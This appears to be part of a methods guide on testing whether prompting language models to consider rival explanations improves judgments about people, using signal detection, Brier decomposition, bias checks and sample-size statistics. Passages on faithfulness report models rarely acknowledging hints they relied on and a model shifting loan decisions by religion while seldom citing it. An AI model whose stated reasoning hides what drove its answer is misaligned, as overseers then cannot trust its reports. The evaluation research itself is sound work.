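| **Calendar shows local calls at the wrong time** | Another reason | Wrong calendar |

Each fact appears equally often with each answer, so the model has to combine the facts. The writer decides what counts as decisive, but independent readers can check that judgment. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) paired chatbot requests with a harmless or a malicious motive, and kept only those where at least five of six annotators agreed about the motive.

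### Better judgement or more leniency?

Suppose 100 people did something wrong and 100 are innocent. Without special instructions, a model accuses 80 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent. With prompt A, it accuses 60 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent. If we counted only the wrongly accused, we would overlook that the model now misses 20 more of the guilty. With prompt B, it accuses 80 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent.

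Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells two groups apart (sensitivity, or $d'$) from how much evidence the judge requires before accusing anyone (the criterion, $c$). Dong and colleagues give the usual formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

$H$ is the share of guilty people the model accuses, and $F$ is the share of innocent people it accuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.4)$ is −0.25. A positive $c$ means the model tends not to accuse.

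| | Guilty accused | Innocent accused | Right verdicts | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Prompt A | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Prompt B | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

Prompt A only moved the threshold. Prompt B made the model better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

Reasoning prompts can move the threshold in either direction. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models given a simple prompt tended to call statements truthful, while a prompt to reason step by step pushed smaller models towards calling them deceptive. Training can also move the threshold. Dong and colleagues artificially pushed models towards using tools, then trained the original models to imitate the resulting behaviour. This shifted the threshold in four models without a significant change in sensitivity.

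Research on humans shows that training can change people's judgments without making them more accurate. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) discusses Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation. It reports that a reanalysis of earlier experiments found the game usually made players more sceptical of all news, not better at telling true from false. One Indian study did find an improvement, but everyone in it had rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines and varied which set came first, players didn't get better at telling true from false.

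Accuracy alone can hide all this, because it depends on the mix of cases. If only 10% of the people were guilty, the same rates would make 62% of verdicts correct without an instruction and 78% correct after prompt A, although $d'$ is the same in both conditions. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* makes a similar point about news, where the choice of items can make a change in bias look like a benefit.

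Three details can spoil the calculation:

- If a model accuses nobody in a group, $z$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) deals with this by adding 0.5 to the number of accusations and 1 to the number of people.
- That study also leaves "Not sure" answers out of $d'$. A model that hedges on every hard case would then look sharper than it is, so it's better to demand a probability for everyone.
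- Some models just prefer the word "No". Dong and colleagues detected this by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "No" explained most of the apparent caution.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally among the guilty and the innocent. If it doesn't, changing the threshold alone can alter $d'$. AUROC, calculated from the model's stated probabilities, provides a check that doesn't require this assumption.

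### Splitting the Brier score

Verdicts show only which side of the threshold a person fell on. If the model also states a probability of guilt, Murphy's formula, used earlier for Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, shows whether miscalibration or resolution has changed. Half of the people in this example are guilty, so the Brier score is 0.25 plus miscalibration minus resolution. Suppose the model, without an instruction, gives everyone it accuses a 90% probability of guilt and everyone else 10%. Prompt C leaves the verdicts the same but changes these probabilities to 67% and 25%.

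| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| Prompt A | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| Prompt B | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0.042 | 0.208 |

Without an instruction, the model accuses 120 people with 90% confidence, but 80 of them (67%) are guilty, so its confidence is 23 points too high. Prompt C corrects the confidence figures and improves the Brier score, but it doesn't help the model tell guilty people from innocent ones. A program could make the same correction by looking up how often the model's past 90% verdicts were right.

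### What to compare it with

An improvement over a plain prompt isn't enough, because a demand for rival explanations also makes the model write more and hints that it should be careful. A trial should compare "rivals first" with several alternatives:

| Comparison | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Whether the procedure changes anything |
| Free reasoning of equal length | Whether any extra reasoning would do |
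| An instruction to be fair | Whether a reminder of the aim would do |
| Rivals after the answer | Whether the order matters |
| Rivals from another model or a person | Whether the model has to think of them itself |
| Correction by a program | Whether lower figures alone would do |

The instruction to be fair belongs here because it did less for Lord and colleagues' participants than considering the opposite.

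*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares pairs of shorter and longer solutions that the same model wrote with the same plan. For most reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition mathematics problems were no more accurate. Where length did help, the extra text tended to contain checks of earlier steps. In a separate experiment, more detailed reasoning helped, but filler of the same length did not.

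The control condition should use real reasoning, because filler would be too easy to beat. A model that reasons freely may also think of rival explanations without being told to, so the researchers should count them in every condition. If the control replies already contain three good rivals, a small difference in results doesn't mean that considering rivals is useless.

Length matters more when a trial measures how convincing a reply is. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested how well AI agents persuade. The success rate was 65.8% with a model's own reasoning and 70.9% when a repeated conclusion of the same length replaced it. A trial that asked readers which judgement they found more convincing could therefore reward repetition.

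### Does the list affect the conclusion?

A model may list explanations and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Researchers can test for this by editing the list before the model states its probabilities. For example, a model might be judging whether a colleague has lost interest, with a sick relative and a wrong calendar as rival explanations. If the model relies on the list, deleting those two rivals should make it more confident that the colleague has lost interest. Replacing them with a prankster and a head cold should have nearly the same effect, since neither explains much. If confidence rises after the deletion but not after the replacement, the model may be reacting to the length of the list, as people do when they drift towards giving each explanation an equal probability. If neither edit changes its confidence, the model probably didn't base its conclusion on the list.

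In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist or another written structure from which the right decision followed by a fixed rule. The researchers then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but agreed with the checklist both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. Across the four tasks, the models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one.

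The models fact-checked well without the checklist (82% accuracy), which may be why they sometimes ignored it. This problem largely disappeared when a separate tool derived the decision from the checklist. That result supports having a program calculate the final probabilities from a model's estimates, though nobody has tested this approach on explanations of behaviour.

Reasoning models have similar difficulties. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a different conclusion into the reasoning of 12 models. They counted an output as faithful if the reasoning and answer were consistent with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed one of them. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful.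 Most of the failures were mismatches between reasoning and answer, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all written reasoning has no effect on the answer. Failures were less common in legal decisions and paper reviews, which are closer to judging people, than in mathematics and code.

Editing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes may overstate how much the reasoning influences the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models puzzles in which each step leads to the next. When they rewrote a step in the text, Qwen3-4B changed its answer to the one the edit implied 88.2% of the time. When they instead replaced the model's internal activations at that step, it did so 76.9% of the time. A model that sees an edited step may change its answer just because it rereads the text. When a model judges a person,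 editing its list of rival explanations should change the judgement, but such a change is weak evidence that the model used the list the first time.

### Groups, advice and graders

A prompt could make a model more lenient towards some people but not others. The average would hide this, so a trial should calculate $d'$ and $c$ separately for each group. It should also include copies of a case that differ only in the person's gender, name or religion. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used such copies to test seven models on decisions about jobs, loans and university places. When they added one sentence about religion to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision changed, so reading its reasons would rarely have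 revealed the effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues look only at pairs in which the decision changes and test whether the changes favour one side. If $b$ of them go one way and $c$ the other, the standard statistic, McNemar's, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 60 changes in favour of women and 40 in favour of men, McNemar's test statistic is 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The test allows for a model sometimes changing its verdict by chance.

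A model may also adopt cautious wording without changing its advice. For example, it could write that several explanations are possible and then still recommend a formal warning. Having it choose from a fixed set of actions (ask the colleague, check the calendar, wait, issue a warning) would show whether its advice follows from its probabilities. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this test. When Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate chatbot replies, the ratings depended largely on how the chatbot answered and hardly at all on the motive behind the request.

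If people or models grade the replies, they shouldn't know which prompt produced each one, and at least two should grade the same sample. Simple agreement can look better than it is. Wang and Reid report that two models agreed on 88.3% of 5,562 judgements, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.586:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply that the two models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, presumably because one verdict was much more common than the other.

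### Repeated answers are not new cases

A model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often ask it several times. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used 40 repeats per item, which gives a good estimate of how often a model passes that item. But 40 answers about one colleague are not evidence about 40 colleagues. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

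$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per case and $\rho$ is how strongly answers to the same case resemble each other. With 100 cases, 20 answers to each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 2,000 answers give about as much information as 190 independent ones, and collecting more answers per case could not raise this above 200.

Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for the relationship could more than triple it on popular tests. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this by resampling whole groups of related answers. For judgements about people, one group should include every repeat and every edited version of the same episode. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against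 standard confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### A complete trial

A trial could recruit pairs of colleagues or friends. One person in each pair describes the last time the other did something puzzling, such as missing calls or sending a curt reply. The researchers then privately ask the other person for their main reason. Some people will hide an embarrassing reason, but they know more about why they acted than any onlooker does. Asking about the last occasion rather than the most memorable one should make the cases more typical.

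The models see only the first person's account. Each case runs several times under every condition in the comparison table, each time in a new conversation. Every conversation ends with the same question: how probable is it that the main reason reflects badly on this person, and what should the user do? The question must not list possible reasons, because that would give rival explanations to the models that aren't supposed to have any.

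The main comparison, fixed in advance, is the difference in $d'$ between "rivals first" and free reasoning of equal length. If the method cuts wrongful accusations from 40 to 29 in every 100 innocent people, and the model still accuses 80 of every 100 guilty people, $d'$ rises by about 0.3. The trial would need roughly 650 innocent and 650 guilty cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, or fewer if the two prompts tend to err on the same cases. With only 100 of each, even the large gain from prompt B would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 1.13. If discreditable reasons are rare, the researchers will have to recruit more pairs and weight the results to restore the real proportions.

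The trial adds 200 invented groups of four like the one about the calendar, each with an undecidable version that leaves out the decisive facts. The researchers shouldn't keep only the cases that the model got wrong without an instruction, because some of those errors will be due to chance, and the results will look better on a second attempt whatever the prompt. If they want cases of medium difficulty, they should use other models to choose them.

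To test the training, the researchers fine-tune two copies of an open model on the same cases, one with lists of rival explanations and one with free reasoning of equal length, and then test both with ordinary prompts. The training cases come from workplaces, but the test also includes friendships, because what a model learns in one setting may not carry over to another. In Laubrock's study, training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts made a model better at recognising AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but it tended to get the answer backwards in chat messages.

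| Part of the trial | Counts for the method | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | Higher $d'$ and resolution than with free reasoning | Fewer accusations, but the same $d'$ |
| Undecidable cases | Probability spread over several explanations | Near certainty about one |
| Cases with a decisive fact | Confident and right | Still undecided |
| Edited lists | Confidence rises when good rivals disappear | No change, or a change with length only |
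| Advice | Warnings mostly where the evidence is strong | The same advice as before |
| Social groups | Similar gains for everyone | More leniency for some groups only |
| Training | Gains carry over to friendships | Gains only in workplace cases |

If calibration improves but $d'$ doesn't, the method has some value, provided it does better than using a program to correct the model's judgments. A result without a clear difference counts against the method only if it is precise. An interval for the gain in $d'$ from −0.1 to 0.1 would rule out the benefit the trial was designed to detect, but one from −0.2 to 0.6 would be inconclusive.

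### Wrong accusations and missed threats

Whether a change of threshold is good or bad depends on what the two errors cost. If a wrong accusation costs $C_w$ and a missed threat costs $C_m$, accusing somebody is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a wrong accusation is four times as bad as a missed threat, the model should be more than 80% sure. If a missed threat is four times as bad, 20% is enough. The table applies these costs to the 200 people in the earlier example, counting the lesser error as 1 and the worse one as 4:

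| | Wrong accusations | Missed threats | Cost if wrong accusations are worse | Cost if missed threats are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40 | 20 | 180 | 120 |
| Prompt A | 20 | 40 | 120 | 180 |
| Prompt B | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Prompt A helps a manager who worries about unfair warnings but harms a bank looking for fraud, while prompt B helps both. How much harm a mistake does also depends on the action. Asking a colleague whether everything is all right does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it needs far less evidence than a formal warning.

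*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that people often consider 70% accuracy too low for detecting lies in sensitive settings. The model is 70% accurate without an instruction, and in real life most people under suspicion may be innocent. If 50 people in 1,000 are guilty and the model's error rates stay the same, it accuses 40 guilty people and 380 innocent ones. With prompt B it accuses 40 and 190, so about five in six of its accusations are still wrong. To do better, the model would also have to account for the low base rate and require stronger evidence before accusing anyone.
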